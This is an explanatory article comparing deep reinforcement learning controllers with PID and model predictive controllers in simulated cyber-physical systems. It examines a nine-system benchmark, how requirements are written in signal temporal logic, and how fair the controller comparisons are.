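# AI controllers and traditional controllers in cyber-physical systems: how they compare, how they are tested, and whether switching between them improves reliability

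## Control loops, the two kinds of controller, and how requirements are written

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the software that senses and steers it. Cars, chemical reactors, wind turbines and aircraft are examples. Control engineers call the physical process the plant and the steering software the controller. Engineers write the steering rule for a traditional controller themselves, either directly or from a mathematical model of the plant. An AI controller is a neural network that issues the same kind of command but gets its behaviour from training. The training method is usually deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes.

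Engineers disagree about which kind of controller performs better and under what conditions, how to test a neural network that controls a machine, and whether a system with both kinds is safer than a system with one. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied all three questions on nine simulated industrial systems in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*. To understand their results, or others in this field, a reader needs to know how each kind of controller computes its commands and what it means for a machine to meet a requirement.

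### The loop

Sensors measure the state of the plant, the controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as brakes, valves or motors carry the command out. The plant responds and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a widely used control textbook, explains that this feedback can maintain a system's behaviour even when the plant's properties change, and that it lets designers alter how the plant naturally responds. But poorly designed feedback can make the system unstable, and noise from the sensors enters the plant through the commands. Because controller and plant influence each other continuously, a controller that works well on one plant may do badly on another.

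In adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver sets a speed, a radar measures the gap to the car in front (the lead car) and the difference in speed, and the controller outputs an acceleration. MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a worked example from the company that makes the simulation software Simulink, defines the safe distance as 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the car's own speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) it is 38 metres, and at 30 m/s it is 52 metres. The car should hold the driver's set speed while the gap is at least the safe distance, and restore the safe distance when the gap is shorter. The controller issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, ranging from 3 m/s² of braking to 2 m/s² of acceleration.

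In the simulation, the car starts at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a lead car travelling at 25 m/s, and the driver has set a speed of 30 m/s. The initial gap is two metres more than the safe distance. The lead car's speed then rises and falls in a wave. This motion is an external input, which the controller must respond to but cannot affect.

### PID and model predictive control

A PID controller works from the error $e$, the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value the sensor reports. Its command $u$ is a sum of three terms:

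$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the accumulated past error, and the derivative term to the rate at which the error is changing. The engineer tunes the three gains, $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$. With $k_p = 0.5$ and $k_i = 0.1$, a car travelling 1 m/s too slowly gets 0.5 added to its throttle command at once, and another 0.1 for every second the error persists.

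In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) show why the proportional term alone is rarely enough. On their test plant, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave the output permanently short of its target by 50%, 33% and 17%, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The integral term removes the shortfall because any remaining error would keep changing the integral, and therefore the command. If the system settles, it settles with zero error. The derivative term extends the error's current trend in a straight line and acts on the error expected a moment later. It also amplifies sensor noise, and many engineers leave it out. Among the controllers of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% used only the proportional and integral terms.

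PID controllers are simple, cheap and widely used. Åström and Murray quote a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were PID. But the PID formula includes no limit on how far the system may overshoot its target value or on what the actuators can deliver. In one of the book's simulations, a cruise-controlled car meets a hill so steep that full throttle is barely enough. The speed error lasts about 20 seconds, and the integral grows throughout. As a result, the controller keeps commanding full throttle after the car regains its speed, and the car overshoots. Engineers call this windup. The standard cure feeds the difference between the commanded and the delivered throttle back into the integral.

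Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits directly, at the price of needing a model of the plant. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem that the controller solves at each time step roughly as follows:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; V(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \;\; h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0$$

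Here $f$ is the model, which predicts the next state $x_{k+1}$ from the present state and command. The function $l$ assigns each predicted step a penalty, such as for distance from the driver's speed, and $V$ estimates the total penalty after the last step. The inequality $h \ge 0$ expresses the limits. The solver searches for the sequence of $N$ commands that has the lowest total penalty and whose predicted results stay within those limits. The controller applies only the first command, measures the new state, and solves the problem again.

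For the cruise-control car, MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System*, the reference page for the controller, gives a default horizon of 30 steps of 0.1 seconds, or three seconds in total. Full braking reduces the car's speed by 9 m/s in that time, but a complete stop from 30 m/s takes ten seconds. A plan can therefore look safe throughout its horizon and still lead to a state from which no permitted braking will keep the required distance. Designers guard against this with a longer horizon, which requires more computing time, or with an extra constraint on the final predicted state. Computing time is already limited because the optimisation has to finish before the next command is due, and Reiter and colleagues point out that for nonlinear models the solving time often has no upper bound.

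### Deep reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies what counts as success and an algorithm learns the control rule. The state is what the controller observes at each step, and the action is the command it issues. The engineer writes a function that computes the reward, a number, after each step. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning (DRL) it is a neural network. Training runs the policy repeatedly, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network to increase the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than earlier ones. When training ends, engineers install the best policy as the controller, as *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes.

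MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* applies this to the same car. The state consists of three numbers: the error between the car's speed and a reference speed, the accumulated error, and the car's own speed. (The first two are what a PID controller without its derivative term would use.) The action is an acceleration within the same limits as before. The reward at step $t$ is

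$$r_t = -\left(0.1\,e_t^2 + u_{t-1}^2\right) + M_t$$

where $e_t$ is the speed error, $u_{t-1}$ is the previous command, and $M_t$ is a bonus of 1 whenever the speed is within 0.5 m/s of the reference. A car that is 2 m/s off and has just accelerated at 1 m/s² scores −1.4. A car that holds the reference speed exactly, without accelerating or braking, scores 1. Training takes 500 runs of at most 60 seconds each, a little over eight hours of simulated driving, and the initial gap varies at random between 31 and 90 metres.

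Most DRL algorithms for control train two networks together. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and its estimates indicate which way to adjust the actor. Five algorithms recur in the literature on AI controllers:

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains an actor that gives one definite action for each state, and adds random noise during training so that it tries other actions too.
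- TD3 (twin-delayed DDPG) adds a second critic, because a single critic tends to overestimate future reward.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) pays a bonus for randomness in the policy, which encourages exploration.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) caps how far each update can move the policy, so that one bad batch of experience does not wreck it.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) reinforces an action according to how much better it turned out than the critic expected.

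The heavy computation in DRL happens before deployment. Afterwards, the controller evaluates one network per step, which is fast and takes a predictable amount of time. However, changing the safe distance may require retraining a DRL controller, whereas an engineer can change it in an MPC controller by editing a constraint.

### Where each controller keeps its safety limits

In the MPC version of the cruise control, the safe distance is an explicit constraint, alongside limits on speed and acceleration. In the DRL version that Song and colleagues built, the reward function subtracts a penalty when the car breaks the safe distance and adds points for staying close to the target speed. A policy that briefly breaks the safe distance can therefore outscore one that never does if it gains enough points elsewhere, and training will then favour it.

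The reward in MathWorks' example has no distance term, and distance matters in only two ways. When the gap is shorter than the safe distance, the reference speed becomes the lead car's speed or the driver's set speed, whichever is lower. A run also ends early if the gap falls below zero, meaning the cars have collided. Matching the lead car's speed stops the gap from shrinking but doesn't widen it, so the function rewards good speed tracking and can't serve as a safety requirement. For example, a car that settles 40 metres behind a lead car at a steady 25 m/s, where the safe distance is 45 metres, gets the full reward at every step.

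Explicit constraints also don't guarantee that a plant stays within its limits. According to MathWorks' *Specify Constraints*, limits on a plant's outputs are soft by default in its MPC software, so the solver may violate them for a penalty. The plan must satisfy any hard constraints, but if a disturbance makes this impossible, the solver fails and the controller repeats its last command. If this continues, the system can lose control of the plant. Even when a plan meets every hard constraint, it does so only in the model's prediction, and the real plant may behave differently.

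Both designs may end up using penalties, but the more important difference is when they apply the limit. An MPC controller checks its predictions against the limit at every step while the machine is running. A penalty in a reward function shapes the policy during training and is not applied afterwards. Reiter and colleagues rate constraint handling as inherent to MPC and hard to achieve in reinforcement learning, though they call their comparison simplified. Researchers have tried to make learned policies respect limits, for instance by restricting them to a set of safe actions, but Reiter and colleagues find that the resulting policies tend to be either too cautious or still capable of violations. Engineers can also enforce the limit outside the network. MathWorks' *Train RL Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control with Constraint Enforcement* adds a separate component to do this for the same car,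 and other designs switch to a simpler fallback controller when danger is near.

### Writing a requirement down

A fair test of such different controllers needs a requirement that concerns only the machine's behaviour. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such requirements. Its formulas compare a signal with a number, as in "the gap minus the safe distance is at least zero", and add operators for time. "Always" means that a condition holds at every moment of an interval, and "eventually" means that it holds at some moment. Together with "if … then", these operators can express deadlines. For example, *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a tool for monitoring STL requirements, includes the requirement that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units.

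Song and colleagues wrote five requirements of this kind for adaptive cruise control. In the table, "margin" means the gap minus the safe distance, and the intervals in brackets are in seconds.

| Requirement | Formula | What it demands of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | always[0,50] (margin ≥ 0) | Never come closer than the safe distance |
| Soft safety | always[0,50] (speed ≤ set speed) | Stay at or below the driver's speed; the size of any excess matters more than pass or fail |
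| Steady state | eventually[0,50] always[0,40] (margin ≥ 0.2 m) | At some point, begin 40 seconds with at least 0.2 m to spare |
| Resilience | always[0,50] (if margin < 0.2 m, then eventually[0,1] margin ≥ 0.2 m) | Recover a lost margin within one second |
| Liveness | eventually[0,50] (speed ≥ 1 m/s) | Move at some point, so that standing still is no way to pass |

STL also has a robustness value, a number that measures by how much a run satisfies a requirement. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) is one of the original papers on the idea. For a simple comparison, the score is the signal's distance from the threshold. "Always" takes the smallest score in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign.

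Suppose the car's margin over the safe distance is 12, 4 and 0.5 metres at three moments. The hard safety requirement must always hold, so the robustness value is the smallest margin, 0.5. If one of the margins were −0.2 instead, the robustness value would be −0.2 however large the others were, and a negative value means the requirement is violated. Falsification, the standard search-based test for these systems, looks for inputs that make this value negative.

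Robustness values need careful reading. At 30 m/s, a value of −0.2 means that the cars are 51.8 metres apart instead of the required 52, which is a violation but far from a crash. The value also ignores duration, so a tenth of a second at −0.2 scores the same as a full minute. When a formula joins a distance and a speed with "and", its robustness is the smaller of the two values, although one is in metres and the other in metres per second. An "if … then" requirement can also score well because its condition was never met. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, the request signal never reaches its threshold, so no grant is due, and the run passes with a robustness of +1.

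### Average performance, worst-case safety and reliability

People who call one controller better than another may mean several things, including average performance and worst-case safety. Average performance is how closely the machine tracks its target over a typical run. Worst-case safety is whether it ever breaks a hard requirement, and by how much. Two runs can have similar averages even though only one is safe. For example, margins of 12, 4 and 0.5 metres average 5.5 metres, and margins of 12, 4 and −0.2 metres average about 5.3 metres, but the negative margin means the second run broke the requirement.

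DRL training maximises an expected total reward, so it favours good average performance. Reiter and colleagues add that large but rare deviations are particularly hard for these algorithms to learn from. Measurements can also emphasise the average. Song and colleagues report a "maximum error" for each controller, but this is the average of the largest errors from 100 simulations, so one terrible run among 99 good ones has little effect on it.

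Reliability across conditions is how well a controller's performance and safety hold up when conditions change, such as when the load is heavier, a sensor is noisier or the lead car brakes harder. MathWorks' DRL controller trained on initial gaps of 31 metres and more, so a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead would be outside its training range. Reiter and colleagues write that reinforcement-learning policies can work outside that range to some extent, but hardly predictably. MPC carries over to new conditions to the extent that its model stays accurate. If an icy road cut braking to a third of what the model assumes, the MPC controller would plan on braking that the car could not deliver.

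## The nine-system simulation benchmark

Companies rarely publish the control software of real machines. Before 2022, public collections contained either traditional controllers only or neural networks for simple exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart. Song and colleagues gathered nine more realistic simulated systems, trained AI controllers for each, and ran both kinds of controller on the same random inputs. They concluded that AI controllers do as well as traditional ones or better in most of the systems. But their detailed results show that on hard safety, the AI controllers beat only PID controllers and never MPC.

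### The systems and their built-in controllers

All nine systems are Simulink models that Song and colleagues took from the examples in MathWorks' control toolboxes and from research papers. They looked for open models of industrial complexity with enough documentation to design a reward function. Each model already had a working traditional controller.

| System | Domain | Built-in controller | What the AI controller commands | Hard safety requirement |
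|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Driving assistance | MPC | Acceleration | Never closer than the safe distance, for 50 s |
| Lane keeping | Driving assistance | MPC | Steering angle | Within 0.85 m of the lane's centre, for 15 s |
| Automatic parking | Driving assistance | MPC | Speed and steering angle | Within 1 m of the planned path, for 12 s |
| Chemical reactor | Chemical processing | MPC | Coolant temperature | Concentration within 0.5 of its target, from 25 to 30 s |
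| Rocket landing | Aerospace | MPC | Two thrusters | Within 0.5 m of the landing spot, from 14.8 to 15 s |
| Fuel control | Powertrain | PI and feedforward | Fuel command | Air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of its reference, for 30 s |
| Wind turbine | Power grid | PID and lookup table | Generator torque | Blade pitch at most 14.2 degrees, from 30 to 630 s |
| Steam condenser | Thermal systems | PID | Cooling water flow | Pressure within 0.5 of its reference, from 30 to 35 s |
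| Water tank | Water storage | PID | Pump voltage | Level within 0.2 of its reference, in three one-second windows |

Song and colleagues measure complexity by the number of Simulink blocks, the basic units of a model. This count is a poor measure of how hard a plant is to control. The water tank has 919 blocks but only one inflow to regulate, while the rocket has 175 blocks and must steer its descent with two thrusters.

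In the wind turbine, the AI controller replaced only the lookup table that sets the generator's torque. The original PID controller continued to set the pitch of the blades.

"Hard safety" means staying out of danger for the whole run for the cars, but for the reactor, the rocket, the condenser and the water tank, it means being close to a target during a short window, which lasts a fifth of a second for the rocket.

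### Training and selecting the AI controllers

The project page *ai cps construction* divides the work into five steps: analysing the environment, designing the reward, configuring the learning algorithm and its networks, training, and deployment. When something failed at a late step, the group went back to an earlier one. The AI controllers usually received the same measurements as the traditional controllers they replaced, and sometimes fewer. The group trained them with the five algorithms described earlier: DDPG, TD3, A2C, PPO and SAC. By default, the scripts in the project's *Replication Package* end training after 5,000 runs, but the user can stop it earlier if the average reward has levelled off.

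Song and colleagues varied the algorithm, configuration and reward function, and write that they kept the best variant for each system. But their results cover 23 AI controllers, from one for the rocket to four for lane keeping, so they probably kept the best version of each algorithm that worked. According to the construction page, only controllers with "competitive performance" entered the comparison. Neither source gives how many controllers the group discarded.

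### Five classes of requirement and their scores

For the comparison, Song and colleagues generated 100 random input signals and simulated each system with its traditional and its AI controllers. The requirements fall into the same five classes as those for the cruise-control car, and each class has its own score:

- **Hard safety:** the share of the 100 runs without a violation.
- **Soft safety:** two scores, the average error in a run and the largest error in a run, each averaged over the 100 runs.
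- **Steady state:** the percentage of moments at which the system is in its stable condition, such as having 0.2 metres to spare.
- **Resilience:** the share of departures from the stable condition that end within the deadline, which is five seconds for the turbine and one second elsewhere.
- **Liveness:** the share of runs in which the system moves at some point.

Only the hard and soft safety requirements apply to all nine systems. Steady state applies to eight (all but the rocket), resilience applies to five, and liveness applies to four.

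### Adaptive cruise control from training to test

The page *concrete example* describes the cruise-control car. The AI controller receives five numbers: the driver's set speed, the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed between the two cars, the current safe distance, and the car's own speed. Its actor network passes them through four layers of 64, 128, 256 and 64 units and outputs one number, which a final step scales to the permitted range of acceleration. The network has about 58,000 adjustable parameters, compared with a PID controller's three gains. The critic network is similar in size, and its learning rate is ten times the actor's.

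The reward gives the car points when its speed is within a threshold of a target speed, and penalises a gap shorter than the safe distance. When the gap to the lead car is long enough, the target is the driver's set speed; otherwise, it is the lead car's speed. Training runs last up to 30 seconds, or 300 steps of a tenth of a second. At first, the simulator ends many runs early because the car has reached a state that makes further training pointless. From about the 130th run, the car lasts the full 300 steps, and the reward continues to rise.

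Test runs last 50 seconds, which can matter if the lead car reaches speeds or distances in the last 20 seconds that it never reached in training. The random input is the lead car's acceleration. The baseline is the built-in MPC controller, which plans five seconds ahead using a linear model of both cars.

If the lead car brakes 25 seconds into a run, the gap might fall to 0.3 metres less than the safe distance, and the following car might take 0.8 seconds to regain its 0.2 metres of spare distance. The run would fail hard safety but get full marks for resilience, because the car recovered within a second. Its steady-state score would be 98.4%, because the car lacked the spare distance at only 8 of 500 moments. The score is more lenient than the steady-state formula, which requires 40 uninterrupted seconds that this run doesn't contain.

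The scoring also fails to penalize an overcautious controller. A car that slowed to 2 m/s and stayed there would get perfect marks in all five classes as long as the lead car drove on. It would keep its distance, never exceed the driver's chosen speed, and satisfy liveness because it had at some point moved faster than 1 m/s. None of the five classes measures how closely the car holds the chosen speed, although that is the purpose of cruise control. Song and colleagues take the clean liveness scores as a sign that no controller was overcautious, but the liveness test for cruise control is too weak to show that.

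The AI and MPC controllers both did well on the cruise-control car, in hard safety as well as in average and largest error. (Guided searches later found inputs that made both kinds break the safe distance.)

### Results by class

The table shows which kind of controller Song and colleagues credit with good results on hard safety and on the two soft-safety scores.

| System | Built-in controller | Hard safety | Average error | Largest error |
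|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | MPC | Both | Both | Both |
| Lane keeping | MPC | Both | Both | Both |
| Automatic parking | MPC | Traditional | AI | Traditional |
| Chemical reactor | MPC | Both | Traditional | AI |
| Rocket landing | MPC | Traditional | Both | Traditional |
| Fuel control | PI and feedforward | Both | Traditional | AI |
| Wind turbine | PID and lookup table | Traditional | AI | Traditional |
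| Steam condenser | PID | AI | AI | AI |
| Water tank | PID | AI | AI | AI |

The traditional controllers were equal or better on hard safety in seven of the nine systems. The exceptions were the steam condenser and the water tank, where the PID controller made the system oscillate around its target and a brief overshoot broke the limit. The AI controllers issued steadier commands and did not overshoot. Song and colleagues name parking and the wind turbine as the systems where the AI controllers were worse. They don't include the rocket with these two, but they also leave it off their list of systems where AI controllers did well on hard safety.

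The AI controllers matched three of the five MPC controllers and did worse than two. Against the four other traditional controllers, they outperformed two, matched one and did worse than one. The outcome depends heavily on which traditional controller the AI replaced, so treating all traditional controllers as one group makes the comparison coarse.

A low average error came with a high maximum error for DRL controllers in some systems and for traditional controllers in others. In parking and the turbine, the AI controllers had a lower average error than the traditional controllers but a higher maximum error. The reverse happened in fuel control and the chemical reactor, where the traditional controllers had small errors on average but large ones at their worst. Song and colleagues suggest that the traditional controllers' output may be less stable in these systems.

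The AI controllers did well on steady state in every system where it applied, and the traditional controllers did well in all of those except the condenser and the water tank. For resilience, the only weak results came from parking, where the traditional and TD3 controllers were poor at returning to within half a metre of the planned path in one second. The DDPG controller returned quickly but violated the one-metre limit, so Song and colleagues decline to call it reliable. Every controller passed the liveness test.

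### Do several outputs or requirements explain the failures?

Song and colleagues attribute the failures in the parking and wind turbine systems to the number of things the AI controller had to do at once. Training can go wrong in more ways when a system has several outputs or requirements, because a policy can score poorly on one goal and make up for it on another.

AI controllers that issue two commands did worse than the traditional controller on hard safety more often than those that issue one. The two-command systems are parking and rocket landing, and in both the AI controller did worse on hard safety and on the largest error. Among the other seven systems, it did worse on hard safety only in the turbine.

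However, parking and rocket landing have more in common than two outputs. In both, a vehicle has to follow a path through two dimensions, and the traditional controller is an MPC controller with a nonlinear model of the vehicle. Two systems are too few to tell these possible causes apart. Song and colleagues report no experiment that could do so, such as training separate networks for the parking car's speed and steering, or changing the weights in its reward and measuring the effect.

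The turbine has many requirements, but its AI controller has only one output, so it doesn't support the point about outputs. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) lists four requirements from ARCH, a competition for tools that test and verify control systems. The blade pitch must stay at or below 14.2 degrees, the torque between 21,000 and 47,500 newton-metres, and the rotor speed at or below 14.3. The pitch must also not differ from its commanded value by more than 1.6 degrees for longer than five seconds. The AI controller's designers included limits on all four quantities in its reward, with different weights.

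Song and colleagues scored the turbine on pitch alone, so a controller that accepted a slightly higher pitch in return for better torque would score worse. The AI controller also doesn't set the pitch. The original PID controller still does that, and the AI controller can influence it only through the generator's speed. The soft-safety score measures how far the pitch is from zero, but a turbine turns its blades to regulate the generator's speed, so a smaller angle is not in itself better control.

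It is doubtful that the AI controllers even did worse on the turbine. When Song and colleagues later searched for violations of the pitch limit, they found them with the traditional controller but not with either AI controller. The turbine is therefore weak evidence about AI controllers in general. It remains plausible that AI controllers do worse when their reward combines too many goals, but the evidence for this comes mainly from parking and the rocket. The cruise-control car is slight evidence against it, because its AI controller also had to balance two goals, speed and distance, and did well.

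### How fair the comparison is

The comparison has several strengths. Both kinds of controller faced the same kinds of random input in the same simulated plant. The requirements concern the plant's behaviour, so their formulas favour neither design. Scoring average and largest error separately reveals differences that a single score would hide. The models and trained controllers are public.

The benchmark's biggest weakness is that more effort went into the AI controllers than the traditional ones. The traditional controllers came with the example models, and Song and colleagues describe no attempt to retune them. The AI controllers were the best of many variants, and their designers wrote the rewards with the systems' requirements in mind. A PID controller's overshoot depends on its gains, and an engineer who knew that the water level had to be within 0.2 of its reference could have chosen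 gentler ones. The AI controllers' two wins may therefore be due to poor tuning of the traditional controllers. Picking the best variants also inflates the AI scores, since some variants do well partly by luck. Because the results cover only the selected variants, they don't show how often training produces a good controller.

Training conditions also favoured the AI controllers, which were trained in the same simulation that later tested them, in effect a perfect copy of the plant. The MPC controller in the cruise-control car had only a simplified linear model. A real car would behave differently from both the simulation and the linear model, and the benchmark can't show which controller would then perform better.

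Because extra effort went into the AI controllers, their losses are more informative than their wins. The traditional controllers did better on hard safety in parking and rocket landing. However, MathWorks published both models as demonstrations of MPC, so the tasks may suit it.

Whether the two kinds of controller tie depends on how strict the requirement is. In fuel control, both did well against a limit of 20% deviation from the reference ratio. Yusuf and Gaaloul list an ARCH requirement for the same system that sets the limit at 0.8% between 11 and 50 seconds, which is 25 times stricter. Two controllers that both meet the 20% limit could differ widely when tested against the 0.8% limit.

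Song and colleagues present the results as radar charts, in which every score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. They don't give the rescaling formula, so a reader can see which controller had the smaller error, but not whether the difference was a centimetre or a metre. The evaluation scripts in the *Replication Package* save the original values for each of the 100 simulations, so anyone can recover them by running the scripts.

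A test of 100 random runs can easily miss a rare failure. A controller that breaks its safety limit on one input in a hundred has a 37% chance of completing all 100 runs without a violation. In every system, at least one controller had a perfect hard-safety score, and Song and colleagues concluded that random sampling can't evaluate hard safety effectively. Their next experiment therefore used falsification to search for violations deliberately.

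### Later uses of the benchmark

Researchers have since used the benchmark mainly for its models. The group's follow-up project, SIEGE, reuses the benchmark's systems and requirements, which appear again on the page *experimental systems*. *AutoRepair* (2023), a paper on repairing unsafe neural controllers, covers three of the same tasks: cruise control, fuel control and the water tank. It trains two new networks for each task instead of reusing the existing AI controllers. *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2024) presents a similar benchmark for robot arms, with eight manipulation tasks and several AI controllers.

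In their 2025 paper, Yusuf and Gaaloul compared how engineers had built the AI and traditional versions of eight of the nine systems, leaving out the water tank. The AI version had more blocks in six of the eight. They also reran a falsification tool on both versions of fuel control, the wind turbine and the steam condenser, this time with the ARCH requirements. For the turbine, they tested torque, rotor speed and pitch tracking as well as the pitch limit.

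In a larger study published in September 2026, *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul examined 62 controllers, some of them from earlier research. Of these, 23 use DRL, which matches the number of AI controllers in Song and colleagues' results, so the two sets are probably much the same. Yusuf and Gaaloul found that all 23 have an identical Simulink structure around the network, whatever the plant, and they warn against counting them as 23 independent designs. If the sets match, the nine-system comparison tested one group's template for an AI controller on nine plants, and a different template might have done better or worse.

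Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 study repeated the comparison on 100 random inputs or retuned the built-in controllers. The benchmark doesn't show whether the AI controllers would still outperform a well-tuned PID controller in the steam condenser and the water tank.

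## Comparisons that match tuning, information and objective

In the nine-system benchmark, the AI controllers received more tuning than the traditional ones and were tested in the same simulations they were trained in. Other researchers have tried to compare the two kinds of controller on more equal terms, using drones, buildings, cars and small laboratory plants. Equal treatment usually narrows the performance gap, and the ranking often depends on which error the researchers measure.

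Six things can make a comparison unfair: the effort spent on tuning, the objective, advance information, the accuracy of the model, computing time, and how closely the test resembles the training.

### Tuning effort

Engineers who set a traditional controller's gains by hand often stop when the result is good enough, whereas training keeps adjusting a network to raise its score.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) removed this difference for simulated quadrotors (four-rotor drones) following curved paths. Their traditional controller, a geometric controller, has two nested feedback loops. The outer loop computes the acceleration that would bring the drone back to its path, and the inner loop turns the drone so that its thrust points the right way. An automatic search tuned the controller's eight gains, using the same reward function and kinds of path that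 PPO used to train the network. The reward depends mainly on closeness to the path and has a maximum of 15.

One of the drones carried a rigid arm, whose tip had to follow the path. On this drone, the hand-tuned geometric controller scored 13.49 and the learned controller scored 13.62. Automatic tuning raised the geometric controller's score to 13.79, which reversed the ranking, although both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Kunapuli and colleagues found that in four earlier papers that compared the two kinds of controller directly, only the learned controller had been optimised for the task's objective.

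The choice of baseline matters just as much in cooling systems. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, trained SAC controllers on four simulated heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) problems for an office in Brisbane. They compared each controller with rules like those an engineer would write and, on three of the problems, with a near-optimal reference from an exhaustive search or a planner given future conditions. The table shows savings relative to a fixed setting or, in the last row, to a plant without storage.

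| Problem | Best rule | DRL | Near-optimal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the building before prices rise | 12.0% | 5.6% | Not computed |
| Choosing the condenser water temperature and number of chillers | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Choosing the chilled water temperature | None | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Charging and discharging a cold-water tank | 6.3% | 7.8% | 17.4% |

In the condenser problem, the DRL controller used 2.9% less energy than the fixed setting, but a simple rule achieved more than half of that saving. In the chilled water problem, two common rules did slightly worse than keeping the setting fixed. Zhao and colleagues warn that the differences in both cases are about as large as the modelling error.

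The tank offered much more room for improvement, and DRL beat the tuned rule there. However, the table shows the better of two training runs. The other run saved only 4.0%, less than the rule, so the ranking depended on the random start of training.

### Advance information

A controller that receives the coming part of a path can start turning before the path does. Geometric controllers have terms for this purpose, but researchers often leave them out. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both the geometric and the learned controller the next ten points of the path. Without this preview, the geometric controller's score on the arm-carrying drone fell from 13.79 to 11.94, and the learned controller's fell from 13.62 to 11.56. Preview affected scores in this task far more than automatic tuning did. A researcher who gave the preview only to the learned controller would report that it led by about 1.7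 points, but when both have it, the geometric controller leads by 0.17.

Controllers may also receive different measurements of the present state. *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025) studies a drone that balances a ball, and its title attributes the learned controller's advantage to the extra information it receives. To separate the effect of the information from that of the method, the researchers also trained a policy on the same three error signals that the PID controllers used.

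Traditional controllers sometimes have the information advantage. The process-control benchmark *PC-Gym* (2024) gives its MPC controller a perfect model and exact knowledge of future disturbances, and uses its performance as an upper bound for DRL. A DRL controller that falls short of this bound might still beat an MPC controller with ordinary forecasts.

### The objective

Drone racing shows how much the objective can matter. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, a different group from the one behind the nine-system benchmark, compared a learned policy with two forms of MPC. One form, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance and then follows it moment by moment. The other, contouring control, follows a path without a fixed timetable and balances progress against deviation. The learned policy had no path to follow. At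 each step $k$ it received the reward

$$r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k\rVert - 0.01\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone came to the gate. A crash cost 10 points and finishing the race earned 10.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
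|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking produced the fastest lap in the simple simulation but was also the least reliable method. A time-optimal flight uses all the available thrust, which leaves none to correct deviations. Researchers had previously held some thrust in reserve so that the tracking controller completed the real course every time, but its laps then took 6.12 seconds.

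Song, Romero and colleagues then gave both methods the same objective by training a policy to follow the precomputed flight. MPC followed it more closely in both simulations, though both methods did badly in the realistic one. A policy trained with the same learning algorithm on gate progress instead passed every gate in the realistic simulation, even without randomised training conditions. They conclude that reinforcement learning outperformed MPC because it could optimise a better objective, and that it was no better at optimising.

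Matching the objective isolates the effect of the optimisation method. But standard MPC solvers can't handle the gate-progress reward, so matching also removes an advantage of reinforcement learning that an engineer choosing a controller for a race would want to keep.

The weight on each goal can matter even when the goals are the same. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump. Every 15 minutes, the controller chose how hard the pump should work. It had to minimise energy use plus a weight times the number of degrees the temperature was outside the comfort range. They searched for training settings separately for each learning algorithm at each weight, using 128 trials per search.

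They also tested versions meant to treat comfort as a hard limit. No controller could always meet that limit, because a run could begin outside the comfort range, so in practice these versions behaved as if comfort had a very large weight. In the table, one kelvin-hour means one degree outside the range for one hour.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in PI | 2.50 | 59.1 |
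| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, hard limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, hard limit | 2.76 | 12.7 |

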